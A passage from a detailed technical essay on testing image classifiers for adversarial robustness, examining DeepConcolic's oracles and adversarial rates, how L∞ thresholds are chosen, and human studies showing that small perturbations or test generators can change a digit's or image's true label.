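4. Adjust the step size and repeat. After a set number of steps, give up and try another x₁.

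The search can miss a suitable pair of images. It also begins with an adversarial attack, so it may change labels more often than the linear program, which only looks for the smallest change that switches a neuron.

### Definition 14

Under the 2019 paper's oracle (Definition 14), a test x′ passes if the reference set contains an image x that is close enough to x′ and receives the same label from the network. DeepConcolic's oracle (Definition 12) uses only the nearest reference image.

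The two references from the previous section, p = (0.20, 0.50) with label A and q = (0.60, 0.50) with label B, show how the rules differ. The threshold is again 0.3 in L∞, and p is the seed. The last column shows whether the test and its seed form an adversarial pair.

| Test | Network's label | Definition 12 | Definition 14 | Adversarial pair with p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.50) | A | pass | pass | no |
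| (0.35, 0.50) | B | fail | pass | yes |
| (0.35, 0.50) | C | fail | fail | yes |
| (0.35, 0.95) | A | discarded as invalid | fail | no |

The first three tests are close to both references, so under Definition 14 the network passes if it outputs either A or B and fails only if it outputs a third label. For a test with at least one reference within the threshold, Definition 14 is never stricter than the nearest-reference rule, because agreeing with the nearest reference is enough to pass. Adding images to the reference set can turn failures into passes under Definition 14 but never the reverse, so the same network could fail less often on the same suite after a tester collects more labelled images.

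The last test is close to neither reference, and Definition 14 includes no validity check to discard it. If the definition is read literally, the network fails this test whatever label it gives, because the label has no close reference to match. That can't be the intention, since even a perfect classifier would fail.

On the same page, the paper defines an adversarial example as two close images with different labels, at least one of which comes from the training or validation data. By this definition, the second test in the table counts as a failure but the distant test doesn't. The published rates count adversarial examples, so they aren't failure rates under Definition 14.

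### What the rates are shares of

Each time the tool covers a requirement, it adds to the suite a test pair made up of a seed and an altered image. Sun and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the percentage of adversarial examples among all test pairs in the suite. They don't compare images from different pairs.

This denominator depends heavily on the criterion. According to the preprint, network 9 had 5,537 test pairs for sign-sign coverage but only 105 for value-value coverage.

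The researchers appear to have divided the number of failures by the number of requirements, including those the tool never managed to cover, rather than by the number of test pairs. For value-value coverage on network 3, the preprint lists 215 test pairs out of a possible 218 and a rate of 11.0%. No whole number of failures out of 215 gives that rate, since 23 would be 10.7% and 24 would be 11.2%, but 24 out of 218 is 11.0%. The same holds for all five networks whose value-value coverage is below 100%.

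The choice of denominator hardly matters when coverage is close to complete. But if the researchers also calculated the sign-sign rates as a share of actual test pairs, network 5's rate would rise from 11.4%, at 89.1% coverage, to 12.8%, which is above network 9's 12.0% at full coverage.

DeepConcolic's sign-sign rates for its MNIST network were far lower than the rates for the ten networks here. This doesn't show that the ten networks are less robust, because Sun and colleagues calculated their rates as shares of single tests and used a convolutional network.

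### Results for the ten networks

The networks have three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons, and each reached at least 97.0% accuracy on the MNIST validation images. For each requirement, the tool drew 40 correctly labelled images at random as possible seeds. Value-sign and sign-value coverage were both at least 98.3%, so the table gives only the adversarial rates for these two criteria.

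| Network | Neurons per hidden layer | Sign-sign coverage | Sign-sign rate | Value-sign rate | Sign-value rate | Value-value coverage | Value-value rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67, 22, 63 | 99.7% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 100% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 59, 94, 56, 45 | 98.5% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 100% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 72, 61, 70, 77 | 99.4% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 98.6% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 65, 99, 87, 23, 31 | 98.4% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 98.4% | 11.2% |
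| 5 | 49, 61, 90, 21, 48 | 89.1% | 11.4% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 98.7% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 97, 83, 32 | 100% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 100% | 8.0% |
| 7 | 33, 95, 67, 43, 76 | 86.9% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 3.8% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 78, 62, 73, 47 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 100% | 7.3% |
| 9 | 87, 33, 62 | 100% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 76, 55, 74, 98, 75 | 86.7% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 4.5% |

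The criteria agree best at the extremes. Network 1 has the highest adversarial rate under all four, and network 10 has the lowest under all but value-sign coverage. The order of the networks between them depends on the criterion. Network 9 looks less robust than network 3 under sign-sign coverage (12.0% against 7.1%) but more robust under value-value coverage (6.7% against 11.0%). Coverage is above 98% in all four cases, so it can't be used to decide between the two rankings.

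The second of those comparisons is based on only about 7 failures for network 9 and 24 for network 3. If the two networks had the same underlying rate and the tests were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The sign-sign gap is based on more than 1,500 failures, and network 9 also has the higher rate under the other two criteria. The evidence therefore favors the view that network 9 fails more often on such tests, though many test pairs may share seeds, and the tests aren't really independent.

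Even a reliable difference in rates would be hard to interpret. Each network has its own list of requirements (3,490 neuron pairs for network 1 and 23,602 for network 10), so no two networks are given the same tests. The proposed reading also gives no way to weigh coverage against failures. Network 10 has the lowest sign-sign rate but also the lowest coverage, with 3,143 neuron pairs left uncovered. If the tool had covered them all and every new test pair had been adversarial, the rate would have risen to about 18% or 19%, close to that of network 1. That is an extreme case, but the low measured rate doesn't rule out any value in between.

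The researchers did not independently measure the robustness of the ten networks, for example with a strong attack. They did so for two other networks, both convolutional, which they had built so that one was apparently better. The larger one had 14,208 hidden neurons and sign-sign rates of 1.6% and 1.5% on two groups of neuron pairs, while the smaller one had 1,536 hidden neurons and rates of 7.6% and 6.8%. The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled the smaller network more often. The adversarial rate was therefore higher for the weaker of two very different networks, but this does not show whether it can separate networks as similar as 3 and 9.

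### The distance curve

The rates in the table also don't reflect how far each altered image is from its seed. The preprint sets the threshold to "a large enough number" and examines distance separately, so a barely visible change counts the same as a much larger one.

For networks 8, 9 and 10, the researchers plotted a cumulative distance curve. At each L∞ distance d, its height is

G(d) = (adversarial examples at distance d or less) / (all adversarial examples found).

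The curve G rises from 0 to 100%. If R is the rate when every label change counts, a tester can calculate the rate at any stricter threshold ε as R × G(ε), as long as the denominator stays the same.

Sun and colleagues interpret the curve in opposite ways in the preprint and the journal version of their paper. In the preprint, they say that a more robust network has a lower curve near zero because its adversarial examples are further from their seeds. In the journal version, they say that most of a more robust network's adversarial examples are close to their seeds. They give the same explanation in both versions, that a more robust network takes more effort to fool, but it fits only the preprint's interpretation.

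A single adversarial rate can hide differences between networks. For example, two hypothetical networks might each have 100 test pairs, ten of which are adversarial at a threshold of 0.3.

| Threshold | Network A: failures | Network A: curve | Network B: failures | Network B: curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

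At a distance of 0.3, networks A and B both have an adversarial rate of 10%, but at 0.05 A's rate is 8% and B's is 0%. Most of A's failures come from tiny changes, while most of B's need a change of more than 0.2. The curve is also not enough without the rate, because a network with half as many failures as A at every distance would have the same curve.

Curves for two networks can also cross, so which one looks more robust depends on the threshold. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing measurements at one threshold with a related curve. It gives the share of all test images, rather than of all failures, for which some change of size ε or less leads to a wrong label. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, estimated such curves with strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold of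 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples had an error of 38%, and a network trained with a different robust method had 43%. At 8/255, the first network had an error of 92% and the second 73%. They also reviewed 22 conference papers on robustness, 12 of which reported results for only one threshold.

The distances in the coverage study are less informative than those of Risse and colleagues because the linear program minimizes the change needed to switch a neuron. A smaller change to the same seed might alter the label without switching that neuron.

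### CIFAR-10 and VGG16

Sun and colleagues used the gradient search for colour images. On a CIFAR-10 network, it covered more than 90% of the sign-sign requirements, and on average 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial. DeepConcolic's sign-sign rates for its own CIFAR-10 network were below 2%. The comparison is rough because the networks and denominators differ, but such a large gap is consistent with the gradient search starting from an attack.

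The largest network in the study was VGG16, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For VGG16, the researchers replaced the single neuron i with an arbitrary set of neurons from the same layer that all had to change state together. They limited the set to a fixed fraction of the layer and sampled 2,000 requirements. In another run, they used sign-value coverage and required neuron j to exceed its highest value on the training data.

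| Criterion | Largest set, as a share of the layer | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Sign-sign | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| Sign-sign | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| Sign-value with boundary values | 10% | 22.7% |

All four rates come from the same network with the same weights, so they differ only because of how the researchers generated the tests. Smaller sets gave fewer failures, but those failures were closer to their seeds.

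The run with boundary values had the highest adversarial rate and by far the largest changes. Its adversarial examples had a mean L∞ distance of 3.49 (standard deviation 3.88), compared with means of around 0.25 or less in the sign-sign runs. If a tester set a distance limit that excluded more than about 36% of the boundary-value failures and none of the sign-sign failures, the boundary-value rate would fall from 22.7% to below the 14.6% of a sign-sign run.

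The paper gives no units for these distances. Valid images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so a distance of 3.49 is impossible on that scale. The preprint cites a public copy of the network, baraldilorenzo's *VGG-16 pre-trained model for Keras*, whose sample code takes pixel values from 0 to 255 and subtracts an average colour without rescaling. The 3.49 is therefore probably on the 0 to 255 scale, which makes it about 0.014 on the scale from 0 to 1. This change is larger than those in the sign-sign runs but still small.

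If the sign-sign distances are in the same units, the changes are smaller than an image file can record. In the paper's example, VGG16 relabels a traffic light as a lipstick after a change of at most 0.26 per pixel value. Saving the altered picture would round every pixel back to its original value, so the failure would disappear.

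## The MNIST experiment in which small changes altered the true label

Changing the pixel values of an MNIST digit by 0.3 can sometimes alter which digit people see. This is a problem for the robustness oracle, which assumes that images within the threshold share a true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to violate this assumption. They made small changes meant to turn digits into other digits, then asked people what they saw.

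### Two kinds of adversarial example

Let f(x) be the network's label for an image x, and let h(x) be the label people give it, or a special "no label" value if they find the image unreadable. Both definitions start from an image x that the network classifies correctly and an altered image x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε.

- x′ is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x′) = f(x) but people now read x′ as something else, so that h(x′) ≠ h(x) and h(x′) is a real label.

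The 2018 experiments counted sensitivity-based examples, in which a change alters the network's prediction even though the true label stays the same. In an invariance-based example, the true label changes but the prediction does not. The paper opens with a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while networks that are too invariant still classify it as a 3.

The definition of a sensitivity-based example does not include h(x′) and assumes that the label people give stays the same within ε. The table shows what happens to the robustness oracle's verdicts when this assumption is false.

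| | People keep the original label | People give a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Network keeps its label | Pass, correctly | Pass, although the network is wrong |
| Network changes its label | Fail, correctly | Fail, although the network may be right |

The oracle distinguishes the rows but not the columns, so it is reliable only if the right-hand column is empty or nearly empty. Tramèr and colleagues searched for images that belong in that column.

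### Borrowing strokes from another digit

They used real digits of other classes as a guide. For L0, the procedure was:

1. Take a test image, say an 8, and all the training images with other labels.
2. Rotate those training images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. People should still read each one as the same digit.
3. Pick the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example it is a 3.
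4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply different combinations of these clusters to the 8, and use a generative model, a network trained to produce digits, to pick the most convincing result.

Steps 4 and 5 remove differences that don't affect the digit's identity, such as a slightly longer tail on the 3. They halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the picture.

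The L∞ version is simpler. It picks a plausible target digit (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4) and moves every pixel towards the target by at most ε. With ε = 0.3, a new stroke on a black background can only reach a brightness of 0.3, and a white stroke that should disappear can only fade to 0.7, so the unwanted stroke is still more than twice as bright as the new one. With ε = 0.4, the two values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the strokes are much closer in brightness.

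Neither procedure uses the network under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the distance limit.

### The human study

Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered images. By my count, that is about five labels per altered image. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a label that differed from the original.

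| Images | How the researchers made them | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0% |
| L0 | Automated | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so poor eyesight or carelessness can't explain these figures. Increasing the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 raised the figure for the handmade images from 26% to 88%. The brightness arithmetic above suggests that this is because a person with an editor can exploit the extra contrast better than the automated procedure does.

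For L0, Tramèr and colleagues count 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107 although there were only 100 images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier workshop paper by the same five researchers (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100. It also reports that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the L∞ images at 0.3, but its table lists success rates of 55% for L0 and 21% for L∞ at 0.3. The higher figures probably count every image whose most common label was new, since both papers used the most common answer to decide which images to show to the networks. If so, the strict 70% rule gives 48% and 14%.

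Even 14% refutes the assumption that images within 0.3 of each other always share a label. But none of these percentages estimates how often the robustness oracle raises a false alarm on an ordinary test suite, because the researchers designed every altered image to change the label. DeepConcolic looks for the smallest change that switches a neuron and doesn't steer the image towards another digit, so its share of label-changing images could be far lower. People would have to inspect its images to measure that share.

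### A certified network that disagreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues also ran networks on the altered digits. One came from Zhang and colleagues, who had proved in 2019 that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could make the network predict anything other than the correct test label.

On the 100 automated images at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96 times. It agreed with people on 63% of these images (the paper's introduction says 60%) and on 12% of the 50 handmade ones. People had changed their label on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that almost never changes its label should agree with them at roughly these rates. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same even on images where the correct label has changed.

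A robustness oracle would pass this network on nearly all of them, but it would give a lower score to a network that did better. On the 21 automatically generated images at 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label for seven (33%), while a network trained on adversarial examples at 0.3 gave it for none. The oracle would record the undefended network's seven correct answers as failures.

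The undefended network isn't better overall, because its robust accuracy under a standard attack at 0.3 was 0%, compared with 92% for the trained network. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at thresholds from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people on the relabelled images fell as the training threshold rose. Also training on rotated and shifted digits raised agreement, but the networks trained at large thresholds still did worse than an undefended one.

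According to the researchers, a network can ignore changes this large and still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so cues that have little to do with a digit's shape work well. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good predictor of an 8, and remains one after changes of 0.4.

### Lemma 4: a perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

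Perhaps the fault lies with L∞ and L0, and a better distance would fix the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues define what a perfect one would have to do. A distance is aligned with people's labels if, for every image x, all images that share its label are closer to it than any image that doesn't:

if h(x₁) = h(x) and h(x₂) ≠ h(x), then distance(x, x₁) < distance(x, x₂).

They call any other distance misaligned, and the usual pixel distances are. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, replacing the tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry changes the image by 23.2 in L2, while a nearly invisible alteration of the same photograph changes it by 24.3. Any L2 threshold that allows the nearly invisible change therefore also allows the strawberry.

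Constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, according to Lemma 4 of the 2020 paper. The first half of the proof starts from the assumption that someone has an aligned distance for digits.

1. Collect one example of each digit, ten images in all, with known labels.
2. Take any new image x. Say people would call it a 7.
3. The example 7 shares x's label and the other nine examples don't, so by alignment the example 7 is closer to x than any of them.
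4. Copying the label of the nearest example therefore gives 7. The same argument works for every digit, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake.

For the other half, a perfect classifier can be used to define a distance between two images, which is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Images with the same label are then always closer than images with different labels, which is all that alignment requires.

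DeepConcolic's oracle (Definition 12) is a nearest-neighbour rule, since it uses the label of the nearest reference image as the correct label for each test. With an aligned distance, it would need only ten references and no threshold, but it would also make the network unnecessary, because the oracle could classify the digits itself. With a real distance, the oracle makes the same mistakes as a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares pixels. Whenever the nearest reference has a label that people wouldn't give the test image, the oracle fails a network that answers correctly and passes one that gives the reference's label. A larger reference set can make this rarer but can't rule it out.

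The lemma is less of a problem for the oracle than it sounds, because alignment is a condition on all pairs of images, however far apart, while the oracle only requires every image within ε of a reference to share that reference's label. Even L∞ can come close to meeting this requirement if ε is small enough, but the oracle then doesn't cover larger changes that people would consider trivial, such as shifting the whole digit by two pixels.

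Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people read x as something else. A threshold is safe for that image as long as it is below ε\*(x), but ε\*(x) varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into one another than others, and they warn that a single radius for a whole dataset may be hard to set. Calculating ε\*(x) requires asking people, but arithmetic is enough to rule out some thresholds as too large.

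### Why an L∞ threshold must stay below 0.5

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey:

|v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every v between 0 and 1.

Under L∞, a uniformly grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image. A network that is locally robust at 0.5 around every image must therefore give every image the same label as the grey one.

When ε is below 0.5, the picture fades but does not disappear. If every pixel moves towards mid-grey by ε, stopping if it reaches mid-grey, black becomes ε and white becomes 1 − ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε.

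| ε | Black becomes | White becomes | Remaining contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a toy network that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5, and the network is extremely robust by the usual measure. But rounding also erases a stroke with a brightness of 0.49, which people can easily see. An image that people read as a 4 can therefore become identical to a 1 after rounding.

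### Half the distance between classes

A dataset can give a tighter limit on ε. If two references with different labels are less than 2ε apart, like p and q in the DeepConcolic example, the images within ε of both have a disputed label. The half-separation rule avoids this by keeping ε below half the smallest distance between any two images with different labels.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured that distance in L∞ for the training images of four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. The last column gives the threshold they used in their experiments.

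| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier doesn't have to give up accuracy to become robust if the classes are at least 2r apart. In that case, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust to changes of up to r.

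In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) use the half-distance as a test threshold. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.106, or 27 brightness steps. They add random noise up to that level and report the relative change in accuracy, reasoning that a good enough classifier could avoid any loss.

The rule is good at exposing thresholds that are far too large. DeepConcolic's threshold of 0.3 for CIFAR-10 exceeds even the full distance of 0.212, so two unaltered training photographs with different, correct labels can count as close. A perfect classifier would then produce an adversarial pair by labeling both correctly.

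The rule is much less useful for showing that a threshold is safe. For MNIST it allows changes of up to 0.369, yet people saw changed digits at 0.3. The rule only concerns images in the dataset, and MNIST contains no digits with faint extra strokes. Yang and colleagues say that they measured datasets and not the underlying distributions, and Siedel and colleagues say that their value is unrelated to what people can perceive. On CIFAR-10, the rule allows 27 steps, which is more than the 25 at which, according to Tramèr and colleagues, an earlier study by Sharif and colleagues had reliably fooled human labellers. This matters more for a search, which might produce a convincing image of another class, such as a bird, than for random noise, which is unlikely to.

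The weakness is clearer in an appendix experiment where Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and measured again. The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but half of 0.125 is still twice their threshold of 0.031. That threshold would therefore satisfy the rule even if the labels were meaningless, so for CIFAR-10, passing the check mostly shows that the images are far apart.

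The smallest distance also depends on a single pair of images. To get 0.094 for SVHN, Yang and colleagues had to remove three of its 73,257 training images, including two copies of one picture with different labels. If those copies are left in, the distance is zero and the rule permits no threshold.

### From 0.3 to 8/255

Most researchers choose a threshold by custom, and for MNIST it is often 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) reports that a public competition to attack a robust MNIST network set the limit at that value. Sharma and Chen also found that some changes that far exceeded the limit barely altered how the digit looked, which is the opposite of the problem Tramèr and colleagues found.

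The usual L∞ perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses this limit, along with 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. Its thresholds come from earlier work and were chosen so that the true label should stay the same. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR.

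A threshold of 0.3 is nearly ten times as large as 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for a large threshold on MNIST justifies some of the difference, but it relies on the images being almost black and white. It therefore does not justify DeepConcolic's use of 0.3 on CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

Even a limit of 8/255 doesn't always preserve the label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 network within that limit and collected the 2,629 test images it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images (28%) were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as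 the network. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

This comes closer to a false-alarm rate than the MNIST study does, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. I still wouldn't apply the 28% to an ordinary network, because an attack on a highly robust network often has to make the image look like another object, whereas a fragile network changes its answer in response to patterns that mean nothing to people. There were also few raters, and they were the researchers themselves.

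### Advice from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on thresholds studies whether people notice the change. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255, and a majority from 4/255 upwards. The paper suggests that 8/255 may be too conspicuous for a successful attack. That is a sensible worry if a human operator might catch the attacker, but a robustness oracle can use visibly altered images as long as their true labels stay the same. If people notice specks on a picture of a frog but still call it a frog, a network that classifies it as a truck is wrong.

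*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a smaller demonstration that bears more directly on the oracle. A lecture audience saw two images altered within 8/255, along with a short list of possible classes, and chose the same wrong classes as the network. Two images and a restricted list can't show how often this happens in general, but the paper is right that testers should check whether the alteration changed the features people use to recognise the object before counting a changed label as a failure.

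A threshold also does not determine how visible a change is. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that changes of up to 8/255 on greyscale ballot images were imperceptible and became noticeable at 16/255, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% detection rate above unless the type of image matters a great deal. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at images from four attacks, all with the same L∞ limit of 16. They flagged 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from two of the others. The instructions made them flag exactly half of the images, so these figures show that some attacks were much more visible than others under the same limit, but not how visible each one was.

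Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, argues that researchers must check whether pixel distances match human judgement. He compared random noise with structured changes of the same L2 size on CIFAR-10, using a separately trained network as a proxy for human viewers. At a distance of 16, the network still recognised 49% of the images with structured changes but only about 15% of the noisy ones. Borji's pilot with real people had five participants, too few to confirm the difference.

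Other researchers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports learned similarity scores alongside its L∞ limits and does not call any of its changes imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) does much the same with a limit of 8/255, and compares the change to cropping an image by two pixels.

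There are also proposals for choosing the number itself. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) complains that researchers have picked thresholds arbitrarily for each dataset. It suggests fixing a target for the attack's success rate,

η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at ε) / (ordinary accuracy),

and choosing the ε that reaches it. A tester who did this separately for each classifier would make all their failure rates equal, and would have to compare the values of ε instead. *RoBIC* (2021) had already proposed a measure of that kind, the distortion that halves a classifier's accuracy. Both methods replace an arbitrary distance with a target rate, but neither asks what people see, so the resulting ε could easily be large enough to change the true label.

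A simpler precaution is to report more than one threshold. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 throughout and repeats a central comparison at 8/255. The robust models were slightly less accurate at the larger threshold, but the overall trends were the same. For a robustness oracle, I would also have people check the labels of a sample of the failures at each threshold, since a conclusion can hold at two thresholds that are both too large.

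Even a well-chosen threshold leaves most images untested. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers involved matched people's choices about half the time. That figure mostly reflects the design, because the classifiers in each pair chose opposite labels and exactly one of them had to match each person. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures weren't small alterations of known images, so a robustness oracle would have had no nearby reference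 to compare them with. Reznik and colleagues recommend measuring robustness and agreement with people separately.

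## Generated images checked by 220 people, and the similarity scores used in 2026

Tramèr and colleagues deliberately tried to change the true label, but ordinary testing tools can also change it by accident. Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often this happens in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They ran five test generators on classifiers for three datasets and asked 220 people to label the generated images.

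Every image the 220 people checked came from a tool that started with a known label and stopped when the classifier gave a different one. A robustness oracle with no distance limit would therefore have counted every image as a classifier failure, and the people's answers show how many of those failures were real.

### Validity and label preservation

Riccio and Tonella define an image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list, so a grey smear is invalid. A valid image is label-preserving if people give it the seed's label. If the tool turns a seed 5 into a clear 6, the result is valid but doesn't preserve the label.

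Every tool produced 100 images each for MNIST and SVHN (house numbers), and four of the five also produced 20 for ImageNet. To save computing time, the researchers used one class per dataset: the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and pizza for ImageNet. Two people recruited online labelled each image. For digits, they could choose any of the ten classes or "not a digit". For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, the classifier's answer, another object or no object. The researchers rejected answers from anyone who failed an easy check question and dropped images when the two people disagreed about validity.

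### Results for the five generators

Two of the tools alter pixels directly: DeepXplore, which the researchers modified to test a single network, and DLFuzz, which adds faint noise.

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models instead. For digits, Sinvad uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and another turns a latent vector back into an image. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the latent vector and decodes the result. Feature Perturbations alters the early layers of an image generator. The fifth tool, DeepJanus, redraws a digit as curves and moves their control points, a method that doesn't work for photographs.

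In the table, validity is a share of the images on which the two people agreed, and label preservation is a share of the valid images.

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label preserved | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label preserved | ImageNet: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 83% |
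| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – |

On MNIST, the two generative tools produced almost perfectly readable digits, but over 40% of them were no longer 5s. On SVHN, the average for all five tools was only 38%. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly on SVHN because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep its internal values within the range seen in training. That can't be the whole explanation, since Feature Perturbations did slightly worse than Sinvad on MNIST.

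DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN is odd for a tool that makes such small changes. SVHN images are small and blurry, and they often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some of the seeds too. The study didn't ask anyone to label the unaltered seeds, which would have shown whether this happened.

DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed, because the two pixel-based tools limit the size of each step at most, and small steps add up. A robustness oracle's threshold ε already sets such a limit. These percentages therefore apply to tools without a threshold, and a suite with a tight threshold could do much better.

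### From 100 failures to six

Sinvad's SVHN suite contained 100 reported failures. The two people agreed about the validity of 74 and considered 67 of them valid. Only six of those 67 (9%) were still 5s. The 26 disputed images could raise that number to 32 at most, or to about eight if they resembled the others.

The same calculation for every tool gives the number of confirmed failures:

| Tool | MNIST, of 100 | SVHN, of 100 | ImageNet, of 20 |
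|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 98 | 35 | 19 |
| Sinvad | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | 89 | 4 | – |

Before the correction, all five tools had the same count on each digit dataset. After it, DeepJanus was second on MNIST and last on SVHN. Some of the images that lost their label may also be classifier errors, for instance if people saw a 1 and the classifier answered 7, but a comparison with the seed's label can't identify those.

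The results for a 5 may not hold for other digits, since some digits are easier to turn into one another. The ImageNet figures are even weaker evidence, because Sinvad's 83% is five images out of six.

### Why automated validators don't settle the label

Riccio and Tonella also tested DAIV and SelfOracle, two programs meant to replace human checks of validity. Both use a VAE trained on the classifier's own training images. A VAE reconstructs images poorly when they differ from those it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is invalid.

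The programs set the cutoff differently. DAIV needs a second dataset of images that don't belong, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the cutoff that best separates the two datasets. SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the errors on the training images and sets the cutoff so that only a chosen share of such images, here 0.01%, would exceed it.

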